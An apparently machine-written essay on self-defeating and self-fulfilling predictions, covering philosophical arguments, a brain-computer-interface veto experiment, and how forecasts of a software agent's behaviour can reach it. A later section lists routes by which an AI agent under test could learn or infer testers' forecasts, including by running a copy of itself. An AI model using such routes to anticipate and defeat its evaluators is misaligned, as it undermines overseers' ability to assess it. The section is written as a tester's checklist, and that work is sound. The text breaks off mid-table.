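# Self-referential predictions: when an agent can act against a forecast of its own behaviour

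## What changes when an agent can hear a forecast about itself

A self-referential prediction is one whose truth depends partly on someone having made it. A person who hears a forecast of what she will do may take it into account when she decides, and the forecast then becomes one of the causes of her behaviour. Most predictions, such as the date of an eclipse, have no effect on what they predict. Philosophers have mostly studied the extreme case of an agent that sets out to prove the forecaster wrong, because it seems to put determinism and predictability in conflict. Sociologists came to the subject by studying bank runs and elections. People who use forecasts need to know when an agent can defeat a forecast about itself.

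In *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), the philosopher Amanda Askell imagines a machine that predicts what people will do next with 99% accuracy. It is just as accurate about Bob, one of the test subjects, as long as he hasn't seen its prediction. If Bob sees a prediction that gives an act a probability of 50% or more, he doesn't do it, and if the probability is below 50%, he does. The researchers then ask the machine what Bob will do if they show him its answer. No probability it gives will match what he does, because at 90% he refrains and at 10% he acts. The machine has as much information about Bob as before, but he now sees its prediction before he acts, so its record on predictions he never saw is a poor guide to how it will do on the ones he sees.

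Defeating a forecast, as Bob did, doesn't require free will or stubbornness. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box that has neither. It has a green light and a red light, and when it is fed a prediction of which one it will flash, it flashes the other. A short computer program with no randomness can do the same by reading a 0 or a 1 and printing the other digit. Oldenquist (1967), in *Self-Prediction*, described a similar machine that used punched cards, and remarked that no one would dream of claiming free will for it. An onlooker who sees which prediction goes into the box can still predict correctly which light will come on, because only the prediction fed to the box is bound to fail.

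The example of Bob and the box is artificial, but the effect is common in forecasts about people. Ismael notes that published election predictions influence who votes and that stock-market traders act on one another's predictions, whereas a forecaster of New Zealand's tides can almost ignore the effect.

### Terms

A forecast states, with certainty or with a probability, what a named agent will do by a named time. The forecaster can be a person, a program or a device. A revealed forecast is one that the agent learns before it acts, either by being told or by inferring it. The philosopher Michael Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, gives the example of an insurer who refuses a motorist collision cover because of his dreadful record. Nobody tells the motorist that he will probably have another serious accident, but he can infer it from the refusal. He may then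 drive more carefully and prove the insurer wrong.

An agent's response function, f, gives the chance that the agent does the act after hearing a forecast of p. For Bob, f(p) is 0 when p is 0.5 or more and 1 when p is less. A fixed point is a forecast for which f(p) = p, so it is still correct after the agent hears it. Bob has no fixed point. His chance of acting is always 0 or 1, so only a forecast of 0 or 1 could be correct, but f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 0.

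An agent that reacts more mildly to forecasts can have a fixed point, which is a forecast that is still correct after the agent hears it. In an example with invented numbers, a runner goes out on 80% of mornings when she hears no forecast. When she is told that she will run with probability p, the probability becomes f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p. A forecast of 80% lowers her chance of running to 50%, but 60% is a fixed point because her chance of running after hearing it is also 60%.

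A forecast is self-defeating if making it or learning of it makes the predicted act less likely, and self-fulfilling if it makes the act more likely. These terms describe the forecast's influence on the act, not its accuracy. Both forecasts to the runner are self-defeating, since she would have gone out on 80% of mornings without them, but the second is exactly right. Oldenquist gives an everyday example of each kind. When all the stock-market tip sheets predict a sharp fall in a share, they can cause the fall. A man who predicts that he will take the easy way out of a difficulty, as usual, may do the opposite to show himself that he can.

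### Why the contrary agent wins

A contrary agent does the opposite of any revealed forecast of its act. Philosophers usually call a machine of this kind a "counterpredictive device". The following short proof that no revealed forecast can be right about such an agent is based on *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009). A forecaster has to write 0 or 1 on a slip of paper at a fixed time. Later the agent, who might be a voter in a referendum, chooses 0 or 1. P is the number on the slip, and A is the agent's choice.

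1. To be right, the forecaster needs P = A.
2. The agent sees P and does the opposite, so A = not-P.
3. The forecaster therefore needs P = not-P.

If the slip shows 0, the agent chooses 1, and if it shows 1, the agent chooses 0, so neither forecast can be correct. Better data about the agent or a faster computer wouldn't help, because the forecaster can still only write 0 or 1. Philosophers agree on the algebra but disagree about why a forecaster with complete information should fail in this way.

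The result holds only if the agent sees the slip and always acts contrary to it. Rummens and Cuypers contrast this agent with a "fatalist" one, which always does what the revealed forecast states. For the fatalist, A = P, so the forecaster has to solve only P = P, and either number comes true. In both cases the forecaster needs a solution to P = f(P), where f is the agent's response to the forecast, and only some response functions have one. The result also requires the forecast to be specific. A forecast that the voter will choose either 0 or 1 is true whatever she does. Such forecasts are of little use, but Scriven concedes that they are always available against a contrary agent.

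### Four conditions for defeating a forecast

Outside the algebra, an agent can defeat a forecast of its own behaviour only if four things hold.

1. The forecast can get to the agent in time and in a form the agent can use. This is communicability.
2. Some action other than the forecast one is open to the agent.
3. The agent can still carry out that other action from its present physical state in the time left. This is reachability.
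4. The agent's choice depends on the forecast.

Scriven based his argument on similar requirements. His agent is physically capable of each alternative, wants to falsify the forecast, and can work out the forecast before choosing. He treats the second and third conditions above as one, but one can hold without the other, as the example of an ordinary dinner shows.

A woman tells her friend, "You will order the fish." He likes proving people wrong, and there is lamb on the menu, so he orders the lamb. The following variations each change one detail, and in each he would have ordered the fish if she had said nothing.

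She could write the forecast on a napkin and keep it folded until the waiter has gone. He can't read it in time to act against it, and he orders the fish. She could also say it aloud in a language he doesn't speak. But hiding the forecast works only if he can't guess it, and he might guess it easily if he has ordered fish on his last ten visits.

Or the kitchen may have run out of everything except fish. He hears the forecast, dislikes it, and has nothing else to order. (He could go hungry. That is an alternative too, and an easy one to overlook.)

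In another version, the lamb is on the menu but the kitchen needs six hours' notice to prepare it. He could have had lamb if he had heard the forecast at noon. At eight in the evening it is still on the menu, but he can no longer get it. The brain scientist Donald MacKay uses a sneeze as his example of an act that has passed this point. He observes in *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?* that once a sneeze is sufficiently advanced, someone can predict it to the sneezer's face without any risk of being proved wrong.

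Finally, he might hear the forecast and be able to order the lamb, but not care enough to switch. Suppose the fish is worth 10 to him and the lamb 6, and let u be the extra value he gets from doing something she did not forecast. Ordering the lamb is then worth 6 + u, which beats the fish only if u is more than 4. If he values surprising her at 3, he will still order the fish. In general, Scriven counts an agent as contrary when u exceeds the gap between its best option and its worst.

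In each of these four cases, the friend cannot defeat the forecast by reacting to it. The forecast could still be wrong for other reasons, such as her misremembering his tastes. When all four conditions hold, the friend can defeat the forecast, but he might not. He might think she knows the restaurant better than he does and order the fish because of her remark. His choice would then depend on the forecast in a way that helps make it correct.

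Someone judging a claim that an agent can always escape prediction can check the conditions in order and stop at the first one that fails, since one failure is enough to protect the forecast. A forecaster has partial control over some of the conditions, because she can keep the forecast hidden, announce it late, or look for a number that allows for the agent's reaction. An engineer building an agent that will hear forecasts about itself has to decide the fourth condition, which is how the agent's choices vary with what it hears. The two-light box is the result of making that decision in the most awkward way possible.

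### Where the problem came from

The modern philosophical discussion goes back to Karl Popper's 1950 paper *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics*, which concerned machines that predict their own future. Popper argued that such a machine, being a physical object, cannot hold enough information about itself to do this accurately. He also used Kurt Gödel's incompleteness results, which show that certain formal systems contain questions they cannot settle, to argue that the machine could not always predict whether it would be able to answer a given question. Rummens and Cuypers find the Gödel argument unconvincing because one could build the machine to print an error message whenever someone asks it a mathematical question of that kind, and the error message would be easy to predict.

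MacKay credited Popper with the logical point but applied it to people instead of machines. In the breakfast example from *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, which was in print by 1957, you are about to choose between porridge and prunes, and an observer knows everything about your brain. He may be able to forecast your choice correctly if he keeps quiet, but if he shows you the forecast, reading it changes your brain, so the forecast is based on a state your brain is no longer in. He can try to allow for that change, but then he must allow for the effect of the revised forecast, and so on without end. MacKay concluded that nobody can validly predict a voluntary act to the person who will perform it.

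That goes too far. Someone who wants porridge and is told they will eat porridge will often eat it. MacKay himself supplied material for a reply in *Man as a Mechanism* (1960), a talk restating an argument he had published that year in the journal *Mind*. He said that reading a description of your own breathing may alter your breathing, but the scientist can calculate the effect beforehand and write a description that is correct once you have read it. The same regress threatens here, and the scientist escapes it by finding what is in effect a fixed point. MacKay thought this was impossible for the part of the brain that takes in the description, since that part would already have to be in the state that reading would produce. His regress shows that a forecaster must account for the announcement's effect, but showing that every such attempt fails requires a stronger assumption, such as a contrary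 agent.

Scriven argued in 1965 that keeping a forecast secret does not protect the forecaster, because an agent with the forecaster's data and enough computing power can reproduce the forecast and then violate it. "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not," he wrote. Lewis and Richardson's reply, *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, centres on whether the agent and the forecaster could both finish their calculations.

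In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton tells a parable about the Last National Bank, which is sound in 1932 until a rumour of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their money and ruins it. His definition is narrower than the one above because it covers only beliefs that start out false and become true through the behaviour they provoke. His main concern was racial discrimination. White trade unionists excluded Black workers from their unions on the ground that they were strikebreakers, which left many of them with few employers to turn to except those facing strikes. As evidence that exclusion led to strikebreaking, Merton pointed out that Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in industries where unions had begun to admit Black members. He called a forecast that prevents its own fulfilment a "suicidal prophecy" and referred readers to his 1936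 paper. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter, lists several other names the idea has since been given, including Popper's "Oedipus effect".

Scriven connects the two literatures, saying his argument grew out of a study of self-defeating predictions in sociology, such as the pollster George Gallup's that Thomas Dewey would win the 1948 presidential election. But the literatures disagree about whether forecasts that alter their own outcome are peculiar to human affairs. Merton held that they are, and gave Halley's comet as the contrast, since predicting its return doesn't change its orbit. The two-light box is already a counterexample. Scriven gives another, in which predicting that a comet will return on a certain date might provoke people to intercept and destroy it. The comet fails the first item on the checklist because it can't hear anything or make choices, but the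 people who read the forecast pass, so a forecaster has to account for them too.

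## Checking whether the forecast can reach the agent

The first check is communicability, or whether the forecast can reach the agent in time and in a form the agent can use. Ruling this out is difficult because an agent can learn a forecast without being told.

### How a forecast gets to the agent

The simplest route is to tell the agent the forecast, with or without words. Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* describes a computer that must forecast which bulb will light and record its forecast by pressing a blue or a red button at 11:59. A sensor detects which button it pressed, and at noon a simple circuit lights the bulb of the other colour. The circuit can't understand the forecast, but the sensor supplies it in a form the circuit can use.

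An agent can also infer a forecast from how other people behave, as the motorist did when the insurer turned him down. Forecasters always run this risk when they act on their forecasts. Scriven applies the point to war, where a commander who acts on a good forecast of the enemy's moves shows the enemy how much he knows. He advises anyone with such secret data to wait until the gain from using it is very large, since the enemy will adapt afterwards.

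The agent can also work out the forecast from the information the forecaster used. Scriven's main argument concerns an agent who knows what data the forecaster has and can calculate what follows from them before choosing. The friend at dinner is in this position if the woman was there for his last ten fish dinners and he knows that she is basing her forecast on them.

Rummens and Cuypers point out that an agent who calculates what a forecaster will conclude must at some time have picked up information about the forecaster, directly or through intermediaries. So even when no message passes between them, we can check how the agent could have found out what the forecaster knows.

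The agent may also get this wrong. The woman might have forgotten the ten fish dinners and written "lamb" because of something he once said about his grandmother's cooking. If he assumes she expects fish and orders the lamb to spite her, he makes her forecast correct. Scriven concedes that an ignorant forecaster can succeed because the agent credits her with knowledge she doesn't have. A forecaster with data that the agent doesn't know about can succeed too. Scriven replies that the agent can hire his own observers, who may learn whatever hers learned.

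### Sealed forecasts

A forecaster can seal a forecast by fixing it in advance and keeping it from the agent until after the act. The agent may know that the forecast exists, and may even trust it. Norman (2004), in *Mind, Body, and the Philosophical Theology of Donald M. MacKay*, compares this kind of trust to a blank cheque, since the agent believes that whatever the forecaster has written is right without knowing what it is. The agent can't do the opposite of the forecast because he doesn't know what was forecast.

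An agent who doesn't know the forecast can still make it unreliable by choosing at random. In one of Scriven's examples, a man tells an acquaintance that he knows what the acquaintance will do about marrying a certain girl, but doesn't say what he has predicted. If the acquaintance uses a random device to choose among n options, the forecaster will be right only one time in n. Working out the forecast and avoiding it does better than this by u/n, where u is again the value of surprising the forecaster. The advantage of learning the forecast therefore shrinks as the number of options grows, from u/2 with two options to u/20 with twenty.

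The seal also has to cover every route by which the forecast could reach the agent. If the woman folds her forecast into a napkin and then orders a bottle of Muscadet for the table, her friend can infer the forecast from the wine.

### How communication fails

A forecast can reach the agent too late, as when a prediction of a diner's order is written on a napkin that stays folded until the waiter has gone. A forecast that arrives just before the choice may also be too late, because the agent needs time to understand it and to do something else.

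A forecast can also be too long for the agent to read before acting. Suppose it consists of a billion numbers describing the agent's physical state at the moment of choice. An agent who read one number a second would need almost 32 years to finish. The forecaster could therefore hand it over a few hours before the choice with little risk that the agent would act against it.

Someone who reads the forecast quickly might still be unable to apply it to himself. A list of particle positions may determine that the friend's finger will be on the word "fish" at a quarter past eight, but he can't work out from the list which dish he will choose. Ismael stresses that her two-light box defeats only forecasts fed to it in a particular form, although a designer could build more complex devices that accept many forms. The same problem arises when an AI agent is given a file of its network weights, the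 numbers that determine how it responds to input. If it reads the file as text, it will probably learn nothing about its next act. But if it can run the file as a program, it can watch what a copy of itself does, which gives it the forecast in a form it can use.

Finally, the agent may not recognise that the forecast is about it. A man who doesn't know his table number can't deliberately defy the forecast "The man at table nine will have the fish", but overhearing it might still give him an appetite for fish. A forecaster who relies on the agent not recognising the forecast should still allow for this kind of influence.

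### The calculating race

Scriven's version of the argument, in which the agent works out the forecast, requires both sides to finish their calculations. If the forecaster can't finish, she has no forecast and can only guess. If she finishes and the agent can't, he never learns what to avoid. Lewis and Richardson object that Scriven simply assumes that both can finish when they are working against each other. How much each must calculate depends on how much the other does, and there may be no pair of amounts that is enough for both.

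For example, suppose the forecaster and the agent each need an hour more than the other spends, because each has to simulate the other's calculation. If the agent spends five hours, the forecaster needs six, but the agent then needs seven. Whatever times we choose, at least one of them won't have enough time to finish the simulation.

Lewis and Richardson argue that the forecaster can't escape the problem by working out her forecast and then reversing it, a common suggestion from people who hear the puzzle, because Scriven's agent duplicates the final version however many times she reverses it. But they accept only that each forecaster has some possible agent that can defeat her. It doesn't follow that a single agent could defeat every possible forecaster, which is what Scriven needs for a human act to be unpredictable in principle. An agent with no deadline could wait for any forecaster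 to finish. If the forecaster had no deadline either, they might both calculate forever, and Lewis and Richardson refuse to count endless calculation as possible even in principle.

I. J. Good wrote about the same subject in his 1971 paper *Free Will and Speed of Computation*. Rummens and Cuypers think Good, Lewis and Richardson were wrong to connect the puzzle with speed. They picture the race as a series of secret forecasts. The forecaster writes 0 and foresees that the agent will respond with 1, so she secretly changes her forecast to 1. If the agent finds out, he switches to 0, and she has to change her forecast again.

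If each of these steps takes time, whoever makes the last move before the deadline wins, and who that is depends on the machinery. We can imagine a faster agent for any forecaster, so no forecaster can predict everything. If both sides calculate infinitely fast, the series alternates between 0 and 1 without a last step, as expected, since P = not-P has no solution. The forecaster wins only if she is infinitely fast and the agent isn't, and Rummens and Cuypers consider this a hollow victory. She wins by waiting until the agent has no time left to react. Against a fast agent, that could be a tiny fraction of a second before the act, when she is barely predicting anything.

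Their remedy is to fix the time of the forecast, as Takács does with the button at 11:59. The forecaster may calculate for as long as she likes before then but can't revise her forecast afterwards, so the agent has a minute to react to a single forecast.

Lewis and Richardson's objection about calculation time doesn't apply if the agent sees the forecast. Rummens and Cuypers hold that Scriven's version has the same structure as their own, and the algebra is the same. But reading a forecast takes a moment, while reproducing the calculation behind it might take longer than the agent has. If the forecast is sealed, fixing its time doesn't guarantee that the agent can work it out before acting, so the objection still applies. Ismael makes the same distinction, saying that Scriven's version leads to questions about calculation speed, whereas forcing the forecaster to reveal her forecast makes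 them irrelevant. The speed of a real agent's computer therefore matters mainly when the agent won't be shown the forecast.

### MacKay's argument about believed descriptions

MacKay thought that one kind of forecast could never reach the agent intact, however much time the agent had. *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay's Contribution to Theology and Science* (Coghill, 2023) quotes his account of how he reached this view. In about 1952 he gave a talk to the Ratio Club, an informal group of scientists in London, about what it would be like to inspect any part of one's own brain. He had noticed that a person could never see certain states of their own visual system, because seeing them would change them. A written description would avoid this problem, but he saw a worse one in the part of the brain that stores a person's beliefs.

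Suppose that any change in what you believe involves a change in a certain part of your brain. A scientist writes a complete and accurate description of that part before you have seen the description. If you then read it and believe it, your new belief means your brain is no longer in the state described. Adding "and he believes this description" doesn't help, since believing the longer version is a further change. Coghill reports that MacKay liked to compare this to the howl from a loudspeaker when someone puts the microphone in front of it. You can still accept the description later as an account of how your brain was before you read it.

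MacKay applied this to the choice between porridge and prunes. He concluded that, before you decide, you would not be right to accept any forecast of your choice as inevitable, even if your brain is a deterministic machine. In his view, that makes the choice free.

The argument works for complete descriptions of what someone believes, but a forecast of what they will eat for breakfast is much less detailed. A vast number of brain states lead to choosing porridge, and reading the forecast may only move them from one of these states to another. Many things that change a brain don't affect the choice, and Coghill gives the remark "It's turned out nice again" as an example.

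MacKay also considered a forecast that the scientist has adjusted so that it will be true if you believe it and false if you don't. He agreed that you would be correct to believe it, but he thought the decision was still yours, because disbelieving it would make it false and so wouldn't be a mistake. Coghill objects that the scientist might find a forecast that you are certain to believe once you see it. You would make no logical error by disbelieving it, but you wouldn't be able to, so you couldn't prove it wrong. Coghill also argues that MacKay's original reasoning commits a modal fallacy, a mistake about what must be the case and what merely is, and he rebuilds the argument in terms of possible worlds.

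P. T. Landsberg and D. A. Evans attacked a different part of the argument in two papers published in 1970 and 1972. As Rummens and Cuypers explain the dispute, MacKay would call a forecast true only if it held regardless of whether the agent had seen it or believed it. Landsberg and Evans replied that this standard assumes what MacKay set out to prove about freedom and determinism. Rummens and Cuypers agree, and call the standard highly implausible because it ignores that acts have causes. A forecast that the kettle will boil at five past eight depends on nobody unplugging it, but we don't usually conclude that the forecast is neither true nor false. Similarly, a forecast that you will have porridge can be true when nobody is going to show it to you, even if you would have chosen prunes after seeing it.

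### What the agent will do, and what it will do if told

A forecaster can avoid much of the confusion by separating two questions. "What will he order?" is about the evening as it will actually go. "What will he order if I tell him he will have the fish?" is about an evening on which she makes that remark. If she is going to say nothing, the answers might be "fish" and "lamb" respectively, and both can be correct. MacKay had something like this in mind when he said that a forecast offered to the agent becomes "merely an invitation to choose how to act".

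A forecaster can go wrong by predicting what an agent will do if she hears no forecast, and then telling her the prediction. A coach who tells the runner from the earlier example "80%" is giving her the probability for mornings when he says nothing.

A forecaster can predict how even a contrary agent will respond to each forecast she might announce, or to her silence. She may know that a friend will order fish if she says nothing, lamb if she says "fish", and fish if she says "lamb", and she could write all of this down for a third person.

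It helps to record each forecast with its condition, such as "if she doesn't hear this" or "if we tell her this figure on Monday". Otherwise nobody can tell later which question the forecast was meant to answer.

### The book of life

In *Actions, predictions, and books of life*, Goldman (1968) suggested that a deterministic universe could contain a book that correctly predicts a person's whole life, such as his own, and that he could read it without making any of it false.

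Such a book is logically possible, as Rummens and Cuypers accept. But for every entry the man reads in time to react, what he then does must match what the entry states. He could respond to an entry about a yes-or-no choice in four ways: do the act regardless, refrain regardless, go along with the entry, or defy it. Only defiance makes a true entry impossible, but if he would defy the entry on even one choice, the book can't be wholly true. His response to one entry may also depend on others he has read, so the entries have to be true together.

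Determinism doesn't guarantee that such a set of entries exists. Rummens and Cuypers say that the reader's life would have to satisfy many extra conditions that don't follow from the laws of nature, and they dismiss the book as a "quirky exception". That seems fair if the reader is contrary, but the book is less strange if he is placid, since he may be happy to find that he will spend Thursday in the garden. A detailed book would also be very long, so the reader might not reach Thursday's entry until Friday, too late to act against it.

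### Questions to ask about a software agent

For a software agent, checking communicability means going through everything that can enter the program before it acts.

The instructions are the easiest place to start, because the developer can read them and check whether they state or imply what someone expects the agent to do. A developer who writes "You tend to delete files without asking, so ask first" has revealed a forecast to the agent, perhaps without thinking of it as one.

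A forecast isn't sealed if the agent can find it by searching. For example, it might be on a shared drive the agent has permission to search, on a public web page, in a comment in the code the agent is working on, or in a test plan in the project's folder. The tester should keep the forecast somewhere the agent has no access to, and check the log of what the agent opened.

If the agent's memory lasts from one session to the next, a forecast it saw in a test on Monday may still be in its notes on Friday. Restarting the program won't remove the forecast if the notes are in a separate file.

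A forecast can reach a language model through its training data, which may include published forecasts about the model or about earlier ones with a similar name. Hiding such a forecast after training doesn't undo the exposure. Checking dates helps, because a forecast first written down after the training text was collected can't have reached the model this way. An older one might have, and finding out whether it affects the agent's behaviour requires an experiment.

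The agent might also infer a forecast that nobody let it see. If it can run a copy of itself on the same task, it may be able to produce the forecast by the same method as the tester. It might also infer the forecast from changes people make to its surroundings because of what they expect, as with the refused insurance policy. For example, they might withdraw its permission to send email just before a task that involves a secret.

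Lastly, a tester should check whether the agent would recognise that the forecast is about itself. A report might refer to a model by an internal code name the agent has never seen, or by a product name that covers several versions. An agent that reads "the model will probably refuse" may be unable to tell which model the author meant. It might also mistake a forecast about a different model for one about itself, so the tester should look for such forecasts too.

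## Checking whether another action is open and can be reached in time

An agent may understand that a forecast is about itself and still be unable to do anything other than what it predicts. It may have no other action open to it, or it may no longer have the time or the means to carry one out. People say in both cases that the agent "couldn't have done otherwise", but the two cases need different checks. To check whether another action is open, we ask what the agent's choices can affect. Whether the agent can still carry it out also depends on how much time is left and what has already happened.

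### What a deterministic agent could do

A program with no random element always does the same thing from the same starting point. The computer scientist John McCarthy (2000) nevertheless wanted robots to be able to represent that they can do something but won't. He models the world as a set of simple machines that send signals to one another. To find out what one machine can do, he disconnects its outputs and lets an outsider choose the signals instead. The machine can bring about a result if some sequence of signals would eventually produce it. The test does not use the machine's own program, which determines what it will actually send.

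In his worked example, each of three machines holds a number, starting at 0. Machine 2 adds to its number whatever machine 1 sends, plus twice whatever machine 3 sends. At the first step machine 1 sends a 2 and machine 3 sends a 0, so machine 2 goes straight from 0 to 2. Its number never falls, so it will never hold a 1. But if machine 1 had sent a 1, machine 2 would have held a 1, so machine 1 can produce that result even though it won't. Machine 3 can't produce it, because anything it sends is added to the 2 from machine 1.

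McCarthy gives two versions of the test for machines that also receive signals from outside. The stricter one requires a fixed sequence of outputs that works whatever the inputs are, while the other lets the outputs depend on the inputs. The two-light box can defy every forecast only under the second version. If it always flashed red, it would fail as soon as someone predicted red, so it has to read the forecast before it flashes.

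Whether an action is open also depends on which part of the agent's behaviour we imagine an outsider choosing. If the outsider chooses the motions of a man's joints, McCarthy notes, we have to say that the man can jump over a building. If the outsider chooses the nerve signals to his muscles, the man can't jump that high, but he can ride a unicycle even if he has never learned. If the outsider chooses only what the man decides to do, the man can't dial the President's secret phone number, because he doesn't know it. McCarthy calls the narrowest sense of "can", in which a person can do only what he actually does, superfluous. For judging a forecast, it is usually most useful to let the outsider choose only the agent's decisions. This takes account of the agent's body and knowledge, which it may not be able to change in time, and leaves its preferences to be checked separately.

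*Simple Deterministic Free Will* (McCarthy, 2002) describes how a deterministic agent can use a list of its options. Greedy John can take one action that would leave him with $2 million or another that would leave him with $1 million. Both are on his list, and his preference for money determines which he takes. McCarthy considers this two-stage process a simple kind of free will. A noughts-and-crosses program has it if it compares moves, but not if it looks up the same moves in a table. The two-light box compares nothing, so it also lacks this kind of free will, but it can still defeat a forecast because it has a second light.

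### List's account and the sceptic's objection

The philosopher Christian List, in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024), gives alternative possibilities as one of three conditions for free will in an AI system. The system must also act on something like beliefs and goals, and control its actions through them.

List finds the alternatives by describing the system at two levels. A complete description of every logic gate in a deterministic computer leaves only one possible next step. A description of the program's beliefs and goals is coarser, so many states of the gates fit it. For example, "It has read the complaint and wants to keep the customer" might fit some states that lead to a refund and others that lead to a voucher, so both actions are possible at that level. List thinks this is the right level for judging choices because we explain what agents do by referring to the options they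 chose between, as economists do with shoppers.

List doesn't extend this to a thermostat or a simple chess computer, since we can explain either one just as well without mentioning choice. McCarthy, by contrast, credits chess programs with a little free will. List also doesn't think that having alternatives makes an agent unpredictable. He dislikes alcoholic drinks, so his friends can predict that he will order something else in a restaurant, but he still regards the order as his choice.

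A sceptic would reply that only one action was possible. List mentions Derk Pereboom and Robert Sapolsky, who hold that everything we do follows from a physical system obeying the laws of nature. On this view, McCarthy's test examines a different system, in which an outsider has supplied signals that the agent was never going to send. List's coarse description leaves a second action open only because it omits the details that rule it out. List answers that explanations of human behaviour depend on the coarse level, without which we would have to treat people like drifting air molecules. That is a good reason to keep talking about choices, but it won't persuade someone who thinks a real alternative must remain possible once every detail is included.

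A forecaster doesn't need to settle this dispute, because the two-light box can make her prediction false even if the sceptic is right. Once someone enters a prediction, the box has only one possible next step, and that step always makes the prediction false. This requires only the wiring for both lights and a rule that makes the result depend on the input. At this stage the forecaster needs to check the wiring, and she can use McCarthy's test to do so.

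### The locked room and the broad forecast

An agent can also be wrong about its alternatives. John Locke (1690), in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, imagines that someone carries a sleeping man into a room and locks him in with a person he longs to see. He wakes, is glad of the company, and stays willingly, although he cannot get out.

Suppose he also doesn't know about the lock and believes he could leave. If his companion says, "You will still be here in an hour," and he tries to prove her wrong, he will get only as far as the door. Her forecast will come true even though he believes he can falsify it. "You won't touch the door handle" would have been a riskier forecast, because he could have reached the handle and proved her wrong.

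A forecast can also hold for a while because the agent wrongly believes that no other action is open to it. A man who thinks an unlocked door is locked may never try it, though turning the handle once would show him that it opens. Because an agent can be wrong about its options, a tester who asks an AI agent whether it could have acted differently learns mainly what the agent believes. To find out whether the other action works, the tester has to try it, preferably on a copy of the system where a mistake does no harm.

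Whether the agent has an alternative also depends on how much the forecast covers. Let F be the set of outcomes that would make the forecast true, and R the set of outcomes the agent can bring about. The agent has an alternative only if R contains an outcome outside F.

Suppose an agent answers customers' complaints, and if it has written nothing by five o'clock, the surrounding software sends a standard apology in its name. The agent can't falsify the forecast "It will send some reply", because a reply goes out even if it does nothing. It can falsify "It will offer a full refund" in several ways, for example by offering a voucher or a partial refund, or by asking for the receipt. If the forecast gives the exact wording of the reply, any small change, such as moving a comma, is enough to falsify it.

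Without the standard apology, the agent could defeat even the broad forecast by staying silent.

A broad forecast that relies on a real limit can be both safe and informative. If the payment system rejects any refund above $200, the forecast "The agent will refund no more than $200" is true whatever the agent decides, and it helps the manager decide how much money to set aside.

### When it is too late to stop a movement

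McCarthy's definition requires only that some sequence of outputs would *eventually* bring about the result. To test reachability, we replace "eventually" with "before the deadline, starting from the agent's present state". In another of Locke's examples, a bridge breaks under a man and he falls into the water. He would prefer not to fall, but his preference no longer has any effect. If someone had told him while he was still on the bank that he was going to get wet, he could have gone another way.

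An experiment with a foot pedal measured how late a person can still stop. Schultze-Kraft (2016) describes it in detail in *Brain-Computer Interfaces for Cognitive Neuroscience and Advanced Mental State Assessment*, and he and his colleagues also published it in *PNAS* that year. After a light turned green, participants waited about two seconds and could then press the pedal whenever they liked. They won if they pressed while the light was green and lost if they pressed after it turned red.

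Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage that begins more than a second before a spontaneous movement. Electrodes on the calf recorded when the muscle became active. In the first stage the light turned red at random times, and the researchers used the recordings to train a program to detect the readiness potential. In the second stage the program turned the light red whenever it detected one, but the participants didn't know this. Before the third stage the researchers told them that a computer was trying to predict them, and asked them to be unpredictable.

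Twelve people took part. The researchers dropped two after the first stage because the program could hardly detect their readiness potentials. The other ten completed about 326 trials each, with these average results:

| What happened | Stage 1: random red light | Stage 2: predicted, not told | Stage 3: predicted and told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed before any red light | 66.5% | 31.9% | 30.8% |
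| Pressed after the red light | 1.2% | 19.5% | 22.8% |
| Began to move after the red light but didn't press | 2.2% | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| Didn't move after the red light | 30.1% | 33.5% | 30.0% |

When the light turned red more than about 200 milliseconds before the calf muscle became active, participants rarely moved. If it turned red later, they couldn't avoid starting to move, but they could sometimes stop before pressing the pedal. The press came about 300 milliseconds after the muscle became active, with a second point of no return somewhere in between. Because a command takes only 25 to 30 milliseconds to travel from the brain to the calf, Schultze-Kraft attributes the 200 milliseconds mainly to the time a person needs to react to the red light and cancel the movement.

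The bottom row of the table is hard to interpret because a participant who didn't move may have cancelled a movement, or the program may have raised a false alarm. To help separate the two, the researchers made the program record its predictions silently, without turning the light red, in 40% of the trials in the last two stages. Many of these silent predictions came more than 200 milliseconds before the participant moved. When the light did turn red, participants almost never moved more than 200 milliseconds later, which suggests that they had cancelled those movements.

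The researchers also looked for a second brain signal of movement preparation, a change in certain brain rhythms. Just before the red light, a classifier recognised this signal with 58.9% accuracy in the ambiguous trials and 50.5% in the trials with random red lights. Guessing would give 50%. So at least some of the ambiguous trials were real cancellations, though we can't tell how many from this result.

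The 200 milliseconds is an average for one task. *Probing for Intentions* cites an earlier estimate by Matsuhashi and Hallett of about 130 milliseconds. Schultze-Kraft co-wrote *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a 2016 review by Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues. They expect the point to vary from trial to trial and think it may be impossible to identify in a single trial. *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* looked for the point in the force on a sensor rather than in time. A movement went ahead only once the force had dropped below a certain level.

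The experiment has a serious limitation as a test of defying forecasts, because the red light was an order to stop, which participants had agreed to obey and lost points for disobeying. Someone who reads "You are about to press the pedal" has to understand the sentence and decide how to respond. That probably takes longer than reacting to a red light, so the point of no return would come earlier for a forecast in words. *Free Will and Neuroscience* also points out that the program predicted only whether and when people would move, not which of several actions they would choose.

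Asking participants to be unpredictable had little effect. Their readiness potentials kept the same shape, and the share of presses that escaped the program hardly changed. Schultze-Kraft acknowledges that they might have learned to evade it with more practice, since each made only about 100 more movements after hearing about it. They could stop, however, if the signal reached them early enough.

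### A timing example

For a software agent, an engineer can often measure each delay separately. Suppose an agent has scheduled a payment for noon. The payment will go out unless the agent cancels it, and somebody sends the agent the forecast "The payment will go out". The agent takes 0.3 seconds to read the forecast and 0.9 seconds to choose again. Cancelling takes another 1.1 seconds, so the agent needs 2.3 seconds in all.

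If the forecast arrives 2.0 seconds before noon, the agent decides to cancel with 0.8 seconds left. The cancellation needs 1.1 seconds, so it comes 0.3 seconds too late, and the forecast is correct even though the agent tried to defeat it. Other arrival times give other results:

| Forecast arrives before noon | Time left after choosing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 seconds | 1.8 seconds | Cancels with 0.7 seconds to spare |
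| 2.3 seconds | 1.1 seconds | Cancels just in time |
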